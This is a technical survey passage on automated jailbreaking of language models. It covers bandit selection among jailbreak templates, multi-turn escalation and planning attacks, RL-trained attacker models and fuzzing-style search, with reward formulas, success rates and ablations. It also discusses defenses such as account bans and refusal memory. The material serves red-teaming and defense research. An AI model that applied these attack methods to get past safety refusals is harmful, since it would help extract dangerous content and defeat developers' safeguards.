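An attacker could also use the exploration budget for brute force, trying all 70 jailbreaks on the first 129 requests and keeping the best one. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of requests can mislead this attacker. For Llama 3.1 70B, they found an order in which a weak jailbreak did best on the early requests. The brute-force attacker therefore chose it and succeeded on 5.1% of the final requests, compared with 67.2% for Thompson sampling on the same order.

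This comparison is weaker evidence against brute force than it looks, because the researchers searched for an order that would make brute force fail. An attacker can avoid such an order by shuffling the list first. With 129 randomly chosen requests, each jailbreak's measured success rate will usually be within about nine percentage points of its true rate, which is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 5% of the time from one that works 67% of the time.

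Shukla and colleagues also argue that bandit algorithms have guarantees that hold for any order of requests. By their own classification, this is true of EXP3 but not of Thompson sampling, which assumes fixed success chances. Even EXP3's guarantee is loose at this scale. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) give the bound as $\sqrt{7TK \ln K}$ in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. With 70 arms and 9,036 rounds, this guarantees only that EXP3 will average no more than 48 percentage points below the best single jailbreak. The case for bandits here therefore rests on the measured results, and comparing bandits with brute force on shuffled requests would be a fairer test.

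### Where the assumptions hold and where they fail

The basic bandit model fits the experiment by Shukla and colleagues well because the list of jailbreaks was fixed, every attempt started a new conversation, the targets did not change, and nobody banned the attacker. Each of these conditions can fail in attacks on deployed systems.

Agents that write their own tactics have no fixed list of arms. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), the attacker combines a request with two tactics, which gives more than 8 trillion possible combinations. UCB could not finish its first step of trying each arm once. Instead, the attacker samples 500 combinations at random before each attempt and uses features of their text to estimate which will work, so a success with one also raises the estimates for similar ones. Slivkins describes versions of UCB that handle smaller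 changes to the list, where arms are sometimes unavailable or disappear for good, as a jailbreak might after a developer blocks it.

An arm's success chance can also drift. In a small, preliminary test, Shukla and colleagues took the weights that EXP3 had learned on Llama 3.1 8B and used them to attack Grok, a model that xAI hosts. The attack succeeded 21% of the time, which is still a serious rate for an attacker who did all the learning on a different company's model. The rate varied considerably with the model's settings and even the time of day. Transfer between open-weight models worked much better. Weights learned on Gemma 3 12B succeeded 87% of the time on Gemma 3 27B, two percentage points less than weights learned on the larger model itself.

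Attempts within a conversation aren't independent, because each message changes what the next one can achieve, so choosing a whole sequence of messages requires planning. The attack program in *AMT-X* (2026) first narrows the tactics based on the phase of the conversation and the target's latest stance, and only then uses a bandit to choose among them.

A target that reacts to the attacker causes a deeper problem, because ordinary regret stops measuring anything useful. It compares the tactic used in each round with another tactic in that same round, while leaving the earlier history as it was. But a different tactic would have produced a different history. Arora and colleagues therefore define *policy regret*, which compares the attacker's results with what one tactic would have earned if the attacker had used it from the beginning. With $r_t$ for the reward in round $t$, which may now depend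 on every tactic so far, it is

$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a, \ldots, a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1, \ldots, a_t)\right]$$

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent that reacts to the player's moves. The proof uses an opponent that makes the player lose every later round if they open with one particular move, and win every later round if they open with anything else. Ordinary regret is zero in both cases because the player's later choices make no difference. But after the losing opening, policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$, because a different opening would have won all the later rounds. A service that permanently bans an account after one suspicious message behaves much like this opponent.

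*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent. So EXP3's ability to handle rewards in any order does not protect it against a defender who watches and responds.

Arora and colleagues recover a guarantee when the opponent remembers only a limited number of recent rounds. The player repeats each arm for a stretch longer than that memory and updates only on the average result. But the guarantee is relative to the best *single* tactic. Against a monitor that looks for repetition, like the one Eykholt and colleagues tested on image classifiers, even the best tactic may do badly when repeated, so the guarantee may be of little use to the attacker.

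Finally, the basic model gives a failed attempt a reward of zero, with no further penalty. Suppose one tactic succeeds 40% of the time with a 10% risk of a ban per attempt, while another succeeds 10% of the time with a 1% risk. Over at most 100 attempts, the first tactic yields about 4 successes on average before a ban, and the second about 6. An algorithm that looks only at success rates would wrongly pick the first. Shukla and colleagues leave differences in cost between jailbreaks to future work.

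### When one success is enough

Regret is a suitable measure for an attacker who has many requests and wants as many answers as possible. An attacker who wants one particular answer can stop at the first success, and cares only about how soon it comes or how likely it is to come within the budget.

In the earlier example with three tactics, choosing at random takes 5.5 attempts on average to succeed once, and using the best tactic takes 2.5. An attacker who needs only one success and plans ten trials of each tactic would almost certainly succeed before finishing them, since the chance that all 30 fail is about 0.1%. Whether 100 attempts would produce 18 successes or 33 doesn't matter to this attacker.

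That calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If the target always gives the same reply to the same prompt, as it did in the experiments by Shukla and colleagues, repeating a failed jailbreak on the same request is useless. The attacker then needs tactics that succeed where the others fail. Suppose tactic A works on 60 of 100 requests, B works on 55 of those 60, and C works on 30 of the 40 where A fails. With two tries per request, A and B together cover only 60 requests, while A and C cover 90. An algorithm built to minimize regret would learn to avoid C because it has the lowest success rate.

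The best order for trying tactics also depends on the resources each one uses. Suppose tactic $a$ succeeds with probability $p_a$ and uses resources $c_a$, the attacker tries each tactic at most once, and the results are independent. Trying $a$ first, and $b$ only if $a$ fails, uses $c_a + (1-p_a)c_b$ on average. This is less than the reverse order uses whenever $p_a/c_a > p_b/c_b$, so a tactic that rarely works can belong ahead of one that often works if it uses far fewer resources.

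One attack can succeed more often than another with one try but less often with ten. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained ten attacker models, each in a different writing style, and used a bandit to choose among them. They compared this with Atoxia, an attack that reuses prompts developed on another model. On GPT-4o, Atoxia succeeded on 48% of requests with one try and 82% with ten, while the UCB version of Red-Bandit succeeded on 30% with one try and 93% with ten. The same reversal occurred on the two other OpenAI models in the comparison.

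These figures probably overstate real success, because the judge only checked replies for typical refusal words. The choice of bandit algorithm had a less consistent effect. UCB beat epsilon-greedy at ten tries on GPT-4o, but epsilon-greedy did better on five of six open-weight models when a trained classifier judged the replies.

Someone who wants only one answer can still benefit from learning over many requests if they do it beforehand on a private copy of the model or on a similar one. Failures there matter little, so the goal is only to find the best tactic. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the lower an algorithm keeps its regret while learning, the weaker the possible guarantee on its final recommendation. Keeping regret low means abandoning weak-looking arms early, before they have been tested enough for a reliable recommendation. Shukla and colleagues'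 exploration phase is meant to find the best tactic, yet they used algorithms designed for low regret. Slivkins notes that such algorithms are usually good at finding the best arm too, though specialized ones can do better.

Developers who attack their own models want to find many distinct weaknesses, but a regret-minimizing algorithm would find one jailbreak that works and keep using it. The program in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* instead blocks each combination once it has succeeded, so every further success has to come from a new one.

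## When does a conversation need planning?

A bandit algorithm credits a tactic with the reward that comes right after it. This works when every attempt starts a new conversation. Within a conversation, though, a message can be valuable because of what it makes possible later.

Suppose a direct request succeeds 20% of the time in a fresh conversation, and an opening message that never gets the forbidden answer raises the next request's chance of success to 70%. An attacker limited to two messages succeeds 70% of the time by sending the opening message and then asking, but only 36% of the time by asking in two separate conversations. A bandit with one arm per message would record only failures for the opening message and soon stop choosing it. The attacker could instead make each sequence of messages an arm, but ten tactics over five turns give 100,000 sequences.

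Preparation also uses up budget. Let $p$ be the chance that a direct request succeeds in a fresh conversation, and $q$ the chance that it succeeds after $k$ preparatory messages. For the same number of messages, preparing beats asking repeatedly when

$$q > 1 - (1-p)^{k+1}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that at least one of $k+1$ independent direct requests succeeds. If $p$ is 20%, a single preparatory message has to raise the chance above 36% to be worth sending, and a series of four has to raise it above 67%.

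### The conversation as a decision process

Researchers usually model this problem as a *Markov decision process*, which has four main parts:

- The *state* $s_t$ is the situation before turn $t$: the conversation so far and the budget that remains.
- The *action* $a_t$ is what the attacker does next. It can send a message, delete the last exchange and retry, restart in a new conversation, or stop.
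- The *transition* gives the probability of each possible next state $s_{t+1}$, which depends on how the target replies.
- The *reward* $r_t$ is the score that the target's reply earns.

"Markov" means that the state contains everything from the past that affects the future. The attacker's *policy* $\pi$, its rule for choosing actions, can therefore depend on the current state alone. The value of a state is the most reward the attacker can expect from there on:

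$$V_t(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\big]$$

A bandit compares actions by their immediate reward $r_t$ alone, while a planner adds the value of the state that each action leads to. In the example, the opening message has zero reward but leads to a state with value 0.7. Asking at once and, if that fails, restarting and asking again has value $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$.

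The attacker doesn't observe the whole state. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the full state as the conversation together with the target's hidden disposition to refuse. A system prompt, a filter or a monitor on the user's account may also be hidden. In theory, the attacker should keep a *belief*, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state given everything observed so far, but attack programs usually use only the transcript or a written summary of it.

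Some of what is hidden from the attacker stays the same throughout an attack. A chat model with no memory outside the conversation computes each reply from the text it receives. If the attacker removes a refusal from that text, the refusal has no further effect. A service that keeps its own record of refusals is much harder to plan against, because its hidden state changes and the attacker can't reset it.

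### Rewriting, branching and escalating

Two early automated attacks, PAIR and TAP, search over attempts instead of turns. PAIR revises one prompt at a time. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) writes several variants of each prompt, discards those that stray off topic or score poorly, and branches again from the rest. The attacker keeps a history of earlier attempts, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation, so a bad attempt only uses up a query.

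Crescendo moved the search inside the conversation. The attacker opens with a harmless question on a related subject and asks for slightly more at each turn, building on the target's replies.

Escalating conversations are also longer than single requests, so their success could come from the number of messages rather than their order. Li and colleagues tested this with a similar attack called FITD, after the "foot in the door" sales technique. A direct request to GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time. Repeating it with small changes in wording, over a conversation of similar length, raised this to 18%, and gradual escalation raised it to 71%. The gap was also large on the three other models they tested. However, the repeated requests all came in one conversation, where earlier refusals remained in the text. The comparison didn't include restarting after each refusal, which would have been a stronger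 alternative.

The best pace of escalation depended on the target model. Li and colleagues escalated to the same final level of harmfulness in four steps and varied only the size of each step. On Llama 3, equal steps succeeded 68% of the time, while a pause followed by a large final step succeeded 96% of the time. On Qwen2, equal steps succeeded every time, while the pause and large final step succeeded only 28% of the time. An attacker who chooses one schedule in advance can therefore do very badly on an unfamiliar model.

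### Plans written in advance

Even so, fixed plans can work well. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker model to write every message of a conversation before it starts. The program then sends the messages in order, whatever the target replies, and a judge reads only the last reply. Control engineers call a plan that ignores feedback *open-loop*. It makes the search much smaller, because the attacker doesn't have to prepare for every reply the target might give.

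Training used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. For each harmful request, the attacker model writes a group of plans, the program runs them all against a practice target, and training makes plans that score above the group's average more likely. The score is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Alignment} \times (\text{Risk} + \text{Detail})$$

where each term lies between 0 and 1. Alignment measures whether the last reply still answers the original request. Since it multiplies the other terms, a conversation that has drifted to another subject earns nothing. When Feng and colleagues removed it, the average success rate fell from 67.5% to 50.4%. When they rewarded the attacker simply for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions, and the success rate fell to zero.

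On AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, SEMA succeeded on an average of 80% of goals across three models with one conversation per goal. Crescendo, which reads the target's replies, averaged 40%. The comparison is partly unfair because Crescendo wrote its messages while talking to GPT-4.1 mini, even when they were then scored on another model. On GPT-4.1 mini, SEMA succeeded on 83% of goals and Crescendo on 48.5%. SEMA's attacker was also trained for this task, while Crescendo's had only instructions. The result shows that a trained attacker can succeed without reading the target's replies, though such feedback may still help.

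In tests with a small attacker model, the success rate rose as Feng and colleagues raised the limit on a plan from one message to seven, then fell at ten. They suspect that the model couldn't write a good ten-message plan. The total amount of text also rose and then fell, so some of the gain may come from the extra text.

### Which message deserves the credit?

SEMA scores only the last reply and gives every message in the plan the same credit. *MJ* (Park, Park et al., 2026) tried to credit each message for its own contribution, using an attacker that reads the replies as it goes.

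Suppose the replies in one conversation score 0.9, 0 and 0, and those in another score 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The first conversation has the higher total, so a method that credits whole conversations would reinforce its last two messages even though they achieved nothing. MJ instead credits a message only with the rewards from that turn onward. For conversation $i$ in a group of ten on the same request,

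$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad R_{i,t} = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_{i,k}$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of $R_{i,t}$ across the group. In the example, the second message of the first conversation now gets credit for 0 and its counterpart gets credit for 0.8. A preparatory message can earn credit too, because the sum includes what comes later. A second version of MJ standardizes the immediate and future rewards separately, then adds them with a fixed weight on the future.

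Park and colleagues tested MJ on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Given up to three five-turn conversations per goal, MJ succeeded on 98% of goals on average, compared with 87% for SEMA.

Their ablations, which removed one component at a time, suggest that finer credit explains only a small part of this lead. Giving every message credit for the last reply alone, much as SEMA does, still produced 97% on the model used for training and 95% on the three others. SEMA averaged about 84% on those three. Other differences between the two attackers could account for the gap, since MJ's reads the replies and runs on a newer, slightly larger model. With only one conversation per goal, finer credit mattered more, adding about four percentage points.

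When Park and colleagues credited each message only with its immediate reward, success on the training target fell from 97% to 91%, which is fairly direct evidence that some messages help later in the conversation. This advantage didn't carry over to gpt-oss-20b, which resisted attackers trained on other models. There, the immediate-reward version succeeded on 27% to 31% of goals, depending on the list of requests, while MJ's main version succeeded on only 11% to 20%. Training directly against gpt-oss-20b raised success to between 88% and 96%, so much of what these attackers learn is specific to one target.

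Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PsychJail*, trained an attacker to choose its tactic explicitly. Before each message, the attacker writes a short analysis of whether the target has recognized the last tactic as manipulation, then names a persuasion technique, initially from a list of 40. The target receives only the message. The design is based on a psychological theory that a tactic becomes less effective once people recognize it, and the written analysis serves as the attacker's belief about the target's hidden state. The reward divides each reply's score by its turn number, so a success on turn 1 earns twice as much as the same success on turn 2.

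PsychJail succeeded on 87.3% of goals across four small open-weight models, compared with 86.2% for TROJail, a trained multi-turn attacker that doesn't name its tactics. Feng, Wu and colleagues attribute PsychJail's gains partly to a rule that rewards success only if every turn includes a properly formatted analysis. But the rule doesn't check whether the analysis is right, and a lead of about one point is weak evidence that naming a tactic helps an attacker choose it well. Naming tactics may still help developers see which kinds of persuasion work on their model.

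### Reading the replies and knowing when to stop

An attacker following a fixed plan keeps sending messages after it has succeeded, and later messages may push the target back into refusing. Most attackers that read replies use a separate judge to determine when to stop. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to make this decision itself. After each reply, it chooses whether to continue, and writes another message only if it does.

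Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to teach the attacker when to stop. Within one or two training updates, the attacker either always stopped after a single message or always used every turn. Once it no longer tried one option, it couldn't be rewarded for that option and so never returned to it. Feng and colleagues solved the problem by training the decision separately. A scorer labeled each reply as a success or a failure, and the attacker learned to predict the label. As they gave this training more weight, the attacker's balanced accuracy rose from 60% to 92%, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack success rate also rose, but it depended less on the exact weight.

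The table compares SEMA-Auto with SEMA and with TRACE, a trained attacker that reads replies and estimates how much each message contributed by masking one turn at a time. It gives the percentage of goals achieved in one conversation, judged on the last reply. The researchers trained all three attackers directly against GPT-6-Astra for the tests on that model, but only against Llama 3.1 8B for the tests on the other two. The attackers' training included most or all of the AdvBench goals but none from HarmBench, another public list.

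| Target | Goals | SEMA (fixed plan) | TRACE (reads replies) | SEMA-Auto (reads replies, decides when to stop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.0 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 73.0 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AdvBench | 54.8 | 21.0 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | HarmBench | 43.4 | 30.2 | 66.7 |
| GPT-6-Astra | AdvBench | 59.8 | 4.2 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | HarmBench | 26.4 | 3.8 | 38.4 |

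The fixed plan did about as well as SEMA-Auto when both the target and the goals were familiar, but fell behind when either was new. That makes sense, because an attacker that already knows how a target will respond learns little from its replies. Reading replies isn't enough, though, since TRACE does this and still did worse than the fixed plan in most rows. No training-free attack scored above 6.3% against GPT-6-Astra.

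However, judging only the last reply exaggerates SEMA-Auto's advantage, because a real attacker can save a useful answer from the middle of a conversation, whatever the target says afterward. When Feng and colleagues counted a success at any turn, SEMA's average on HarmBench across five models rose from 67% to 84%, while SEMA-Auto's rose from 82% to 89%. The gap shrank from about 15 points to 5, so most of SEMA-Auto's original lead came from stopping in time. SEMA-Auto still needed fewer turns, averaging 3.7 where SEMA always used seven.

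### Taking back a failed message

Many model interfaces let the user's software send the whole conversation with each new message, so an attacker can delete a refusal and continue as if it had never happened. R3, an attack built by Novikova and colleagues, relies on this. After each exchange, an evaluator scores the reply from 0 to 100. If the score is no higher than the best so far, the program deletes the exchange from the conversation but records in the attacker's notes what it tried and why it failed. The attacker writes its next message from these notes, not from the transcript.

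With at most 20 queries per run, R3 succeeded on 24% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o in one run and 42% in five. The best competing attack reached 16% in five runs. The targets dated from 2024, so these figures say little about current models, but the ablation is informative:

| Version of R3 | Goals achieved in five runs |
|---|---|
| Deletes failed exchanges and keeps notes on them | 51.1% |
| Deletes failed exchanges, keeps the transcript and is told why the last attempt failed | 48.3% |
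| Deletes failed exchanges and forgets them | 36.1% |
| Keeps every exchange in the conversation | 35.6% |

Deleting failures barely helps an attacker that also forgets them, probably because it then repeats itself. The form of the memory seems to matter much less than whether the attacker has one. The top two versions differ by less than three points, and half of each version's overall average comes from a benchmark with only 15 tasks, where a single task changes that average by more than the difference between them.

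The scores were a poor guide to progress. Leaving the lowest range, 0 to 20, made later success two to five times as likely on HarmBench, but further increases added little. Conversations that reached 80 or more without succeeding later succeeded only 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that peaked between 40 and 60. This is partly because of R3's deletion rule. After a score of 90, the program deletes almost everything that follows because hardly any reply can score higher. Novikova and colleagues suggest deleting an exchange only when the score drops back to the lowest range, though they haven't tested this. An attacker can use a grading scale to detect when the target has begun to engage, but small differences near the top may not be meaningful.

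### Does planning across turns pay?

Attacks differ in their attacker model and amount of training as well as their planning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of planning. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by testing three versions of one attack program, X-Teaming, with the same limits on turns and retries. Against GPT-4o, a version with a fixed plan succeeded on 54% of goals, one that adjusted its plan using feedback on 64%, and a full team of agents that reasoned about failures on 82%. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash, the figures were 27%, 34% and 47%. The three versions ranked in the same order on all four targets. However, each version also had more planning resources than the one before, so feedback may not explain the whole gain.

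Other results suggest that many attacks described as multi-turn need little planning. When MJ succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B, the first success came at turn 1.26 on average, so at least 74% of those successes came on the first message. Feng and colleagues varied how high a reply had to score before SEMA-Auto's training counted it as a success. With a threshold of 0.7, the attacker learned to send 1.02 messages on average, and with 0.95 it learned to send 2.47. Yet the final rewards in all five runs were within 0.018 of each other, which means training had found single messages that worked about as well as short conversations.

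SEMA-Auto's conversations grew longer on harder targets, from 2.7 turns on Qwen2.5 3B to 6.3 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. This could mean that hard targets require preparation, or only that the attacker needed more tries. Some researchers argue that repeated sampling explains most of the success of multi-turn jailbreaks. Novikova and colleagues reply that versions of R3 with the same retry budget differed widely in success depending on what they kept in memory. Their result shows that learning from failures helps, but an attacker can also learn from failures across separate conversations, as PAIR does.

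The inequality at the start of this section helps explain why the evidence is mixed. It rests on the assumption that a failed request uses up a message but has no other consequences. Asking again is then a strong alternative to preparation, which is worthwhile only if it greatly raises the chance of success. Most of these experiments come close to meeting that assumption, because the targets kept no memory of a conversation once it ended and the attacker could always start another.

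If the service closes the account after one refused request, the attacker gets only one try, so preparation is worthwhile whenever $q > p$, however many messages it takes. In the example, four preparatory messages that raised the chance of success from 20% to 30% would be wasted on a target that keeps no record of failed attempts, but worth sending to a service that bans users after one refusal.

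A target that remembers has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose each direct request after the first refusal succeeds with a lower probability $p'$. Preparation then pays when

$$q > 1 - (1-p)(1-p')^{k}$$

With $p$ at 20% and $p'$ at 5%, four preparatory messages have to raise the chance of success above 35%, compared with 67% against a target that forgets. Memory makes the target safer overall, but makes careful attackers more dangerous relative to persistent ones. A test that lets attackers restart without penalty would not show that difference.

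Novikova and colleagues propose this kind of memory as a defense but haven't tested it. The service would keep its own record of refused or deleted exchanges and give it to the model or to a monitor. An attacker could still try to get around the record by opening new accounts, or by practicing on a private copy of a similar model and using the real service only once the plan is ready.

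## How does this search compare with software fuzzing?

*Fuzzing* is a technique from 1990 that security testers use to find software failures by trial and error. A tool feeds a program large numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and records the ones that make it crash. Researchers have since built jailbreak programs that use the same loop, but most of them leave out the measurement that made modern software fuzzers effective.

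### How AFL explores a program

Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *AFL++*, call American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free tool from 2013, one of the most successful fuzzers of all time. They maintain its successor, AFL++. AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* describes a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. Load some starting inputs, called *seeds*, into a queue.
2. Take the next input from the queue and trim it to the smallest size that doesn't change how the program behaves.
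3. Mutate it many times, for example by flipping bits, inserting or deleting chunks, or splicing two files together.
4. Run the program on each mutant and save any that cause a crash.
5. Add a mutant to the queue if it made the program do something new, and go back to step 2.

AFL recognizes new behavior by measuring *coverage*. It inserts code into the program to record each jump, called an *edge*, from one block of instructions to another. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same blocks but follow different edges, so AFL counts the second run as new. It also keeps rough counts, so running a block twice instead of once is new, but going around a loop 48 times instead of 47 is not.

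AFL++'s *Technical Details* compares several rules for deciding which inputs to keep. The target was GNU patch, a tool that applies lists of edits to files, and the only seed was a dummy text file.

| Inputs added to the queue | Edges reached |
|---|---|
| Starting file only, no fuzzing | 163 |
| None (blind fuzzing) | 265 |
| Those that reach a new block | 1,130 |
| Those that follow a new edge | 2,070 |
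| Those with a new edge or a new count (AFL's rule) | 2,597 |

With its full rule, AFL built a four-section list of edits in a format that none of the seeds contained. It did this through many intermediate files that only reached slightly further into the program. But coverage only measures which code is reached, and reaching code doesn't mean finding a bug. In a second experiment with simpler mutations, AFL's rule led to one crash and the other rules to none.

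### GPTFuzzer borrows the loop

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted this loop to jailbreaks. Its seeds were 77 jailbreak templates that people had posted online, each with a gap for a harmful question. Flipping bits in English text produces nonsense, so a language model writes the mutants. It can write a new template in the same style, merge two templates, or lengthen, shorten or rephrase one. GPTFuzzer puts the question into the mutant, sends it to the target and has a small classifier judge the reply. It adds successful templates to the pool and discards the rest.

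One way to choose the next seed is a version of the bandit algorithm UCB, with every template as an arm:

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the template's average reward, $n$ is how often GPTFuzzer has chosen it, $N$ is the total number of iterations, and $c$ scales the bonus for templates with few tries. Because the pool keeps growing, the $+1$ is needed to let GPTFuzzer score templates it has never used.

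Yu and colleagues found that UCB can get stuck on one family of templates. If one seed succeeds early, GPTFuzzer chooses it often and adds its successful variants to the pool. These variants haven't been tried yet, so they get a large bonus and are soon chosen too. UCB scores each template separately, so it doesn't account for most of the recent choices descending from the same seed.

Their alternative, MCTS-Explore, records ancestry in a tree. The human-written templates sit just below the root, and each mutant sits below its parent. To choose a seed, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score until it reaches a template with no children. At each step it also has a small chance of stopping early, so that older templates get another turn. After a success with reward $r$, every template on the path of length $\ell$ receives

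$$\max(r - \alpha \ell,\ \beta)$$

The penalty $\alpha$ makes long lines of descent less attractive, and the minimum $\beta$ ensures that a success always earns something.

Yu and colleagues tested the selection rules on Llama 2 7B with 100 questions and 50,000 queries. The best template found with MCTS-Explore worked on 60% of the questions, compared with 55% for UCB, 37% for random choice and 29% for taking turns. MCTS-Explore's lead over UCB is only five questions. Taking turns, which did worst, is close to how AFL goes through its queue. AFL can use such a simple schedule because it has already filtered the queue by coverage.

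### What made TurboFuzzLLM faster

Goel, Wu and colleagues at Amazon Web Services improved GPTFuzzer to make TurboFuzzLLM (*TURBOFUZZLLM*, 2025). They tested both programs on 200 HarmBench goals with a limit of 4,000 queries. Against GPT-4o, a model from 2024, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 98% of goals and GPTFuzzer on 28%. The table shows the effects of removing or replacing parts of TurboFuzzLLM.

| Version | Goals achieved |
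|---|---|
| Full TurboFuzzLLM | 98% |
| Without the warm-up stage | 93% |
| Older rules for choosing both templates and mutations | 76% |
| Random choice of mutation | 75% |
| Tree search instead of a bandit for choosing templates | 72% |
| Without the new mutations | 54% |
| Without early exit or warm-up | 42% |
| Without early exit | 31% |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% |
| GPTFuzzer with 20,000 queries | 69% |

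TurboFuzzLLM's early exit mattered most. GPTFuzzer tries every new template on every remaining goal, so with 200 goals, 4,000 queries are enough to test only slightly more than 20 templates. TurboFuzzLLM drops a template once it has failed on a tenth of the goals, or 20 at most, so it could reject about 200 useless templates with the same number of queries.

The warm-up stage may also have caused some of the drop to 31%. It tries the original templates before any fuzzing starts, and without early exit it could use up much of the budget. That would explain why also removing the warm-up raised success to 42%.

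The bandit beat tree search here, the reverse of Yu and colleagues' result. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues allowed 500 queries per question, Goel and colleagues allowed 20, and TurboFuzzLLM's bandit uses a form of epsilon-greedy, not UCB. Even when it isn't picking at random, it doesn't always choose the top template, so it may be less likely to get stuck. Fioraldi and colleagues found a similar pattern in software fuzzing, where each new technique helped on some programs and hurt on others.

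### Keeping what works or keeping what is new

AFL saves crashing inputs separately and queues inputs that make the program do something new without crashing it. GPTFuzzer, by contrast, adds a new template to its pool only if the template succeeds. Under that rule, AFL would add nothing to its queue and would fuzz blindly until an input crashed the program. Blind fuzzing reached only a tenth as many edges in GNU patch as AFL's normal method.

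The effect is clearest when GPTFuzzer attacks one question at a time. Yu and colleagues took 46 questions on which all 77 human-written templates had failed against Llama 2 and allowed 500 queries for each. The program stopped at the first success and discarded every failure, so the pool never grew and every attempt was a single mutation of a human-written template. Since no template had earned a reward, the program effectively cycled through them in turn. It succeeded on all 46 questions, in 22 queries on average, when it started with only the five best templates, but on only 21 questions when it started with the 47 templates that had failed on every question.

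When GPTFuzzer tests each template on 100 questions at once, its feedback is closer to a graded score. A template that works on one question enters the pool, and templates derived from it may work on ten. Starting from the same 47 failed templates, GPTFuzzer found a template that worked on 53% of the questions. Failed templates can therefore be good starting points, yet GPTFuzzer discards every failed template that it writes itself.

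The rule also does little to spread the search. Goel and colleagues observed that GPTFuzzer's templates often broke the same questions and failed on the harder ones. TurboFuzzLLM removes a question from the list once any template has broken it. This directs the search toward the remaining questions, but it doesn't help distinguish among templates that have all failed.

### Can neurons take the place of code?

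Ordinary code coverage is useless for a language model, because the program performs much the same arithmetic on every prompt. Researchers have tried counting neurons instead. A neuron is a unit inside the network that outputs a number for each piece of text. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose output passes a threshold $t$ on at least one test input:

$$\text{NC}(D) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{x \in D} h_u(x) \ge t\Big]$$

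Here $D$ is the set of test inputs, $U$ is the set of neurons, and $h_u(x)$ is the output of neuron $u$ on input $x$.

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much coverage rose when they added 500 prompts to a set of 1,500 ordinary requests. Across four open-weight models, paraphrases of the ordinary requests raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by an average of 3%, and jailbreak prompts raised it by 15%. A good measure should show this kind of difference. Another measure records the most active neuron in each layer. Almost every input formed a new pattern, so this measure rose by 33% in both cases, and a fuzzer that used it would keep nearly every input.

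Zhou and colleagues also ran a small test of whether coverage could guide the search for jailbreaks. They began with five jailbreak prompts for Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4 rewrite them over five rounds. When they chose the rewrites that raised coverage most as seeds for the next round, the fifth round produced 32 successful prompts, compared with 12 when they chose seeds at random. This is encouraging, but it is only one test on a model from 2023. Because jailbreak prompts already tend to raise coverage, the method may have worked by picking the rewrites that looked most like jailbreaks rather than by exploring new behavior.

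*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, between inputs that cause errors in several kinds of language model and inputs containing random noise. The error-causing inputs raised coverage by only 0.32% more. Nearly all of the extra coverage came from the inputs being unusual, whether or not they caused errors. Using coverage to guide the search produced only slightly more adversarial inputs (the paper gives the increase as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another). These inputs were not jailbreaks, so the result doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues' test, but it does suggest caution.

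Software coverage also rewards unusual inputs, and it works well because a bug in a line of code can't appear until some input runs that line. Reaching new code is therefore necessary for finding bugs in it. Nobody has shown that activating new neurons is similarly necessary for finding jailbreaks. A jailbreak may work through an unusual combination of neurons that earlier prompts had already activated separately, in which case neuron coverage would not change.

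*RACC* (2026) proposes a narrower measure. It uses a small set of harmful prompts to find directions in the model's internal activity that relate to safety, then counts how many of these directions, and combinations of them, a test set activates. In its experiments, effective jailbreaks raised the score and redundant prompts did not, which was not true of neuron-level measures. Narrowing the measure to safety makes sense, though a set of known harmful prompts may not reveal every safety-related direction.

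### Scoring the failures

Like many jailbreak agents, a fuzzer can score its failed attempts. Suppose a program continues only if four bytes of the input match a secret value. A random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries, and every wrong guess gives the same result. Fioraldi and colleagues describe a tool that splits the check into four checks of one byte each. Coverage then rises with every correct byte, so a fuzzer needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses.

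TriageFuzz, from Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, does something similar with a second model. The attacker runs each prompt through its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B, estimates which words contribute most to a refusal, and rewrites mainly those. If every variant fails on the real target, a scorer trained on the copy gives each variant a refusal score $s_i$. Variant $i$ then becomes the parent of a share $w_i$ of the next batch:

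$$w_i = \frac{e^{-s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/\tau}}$$

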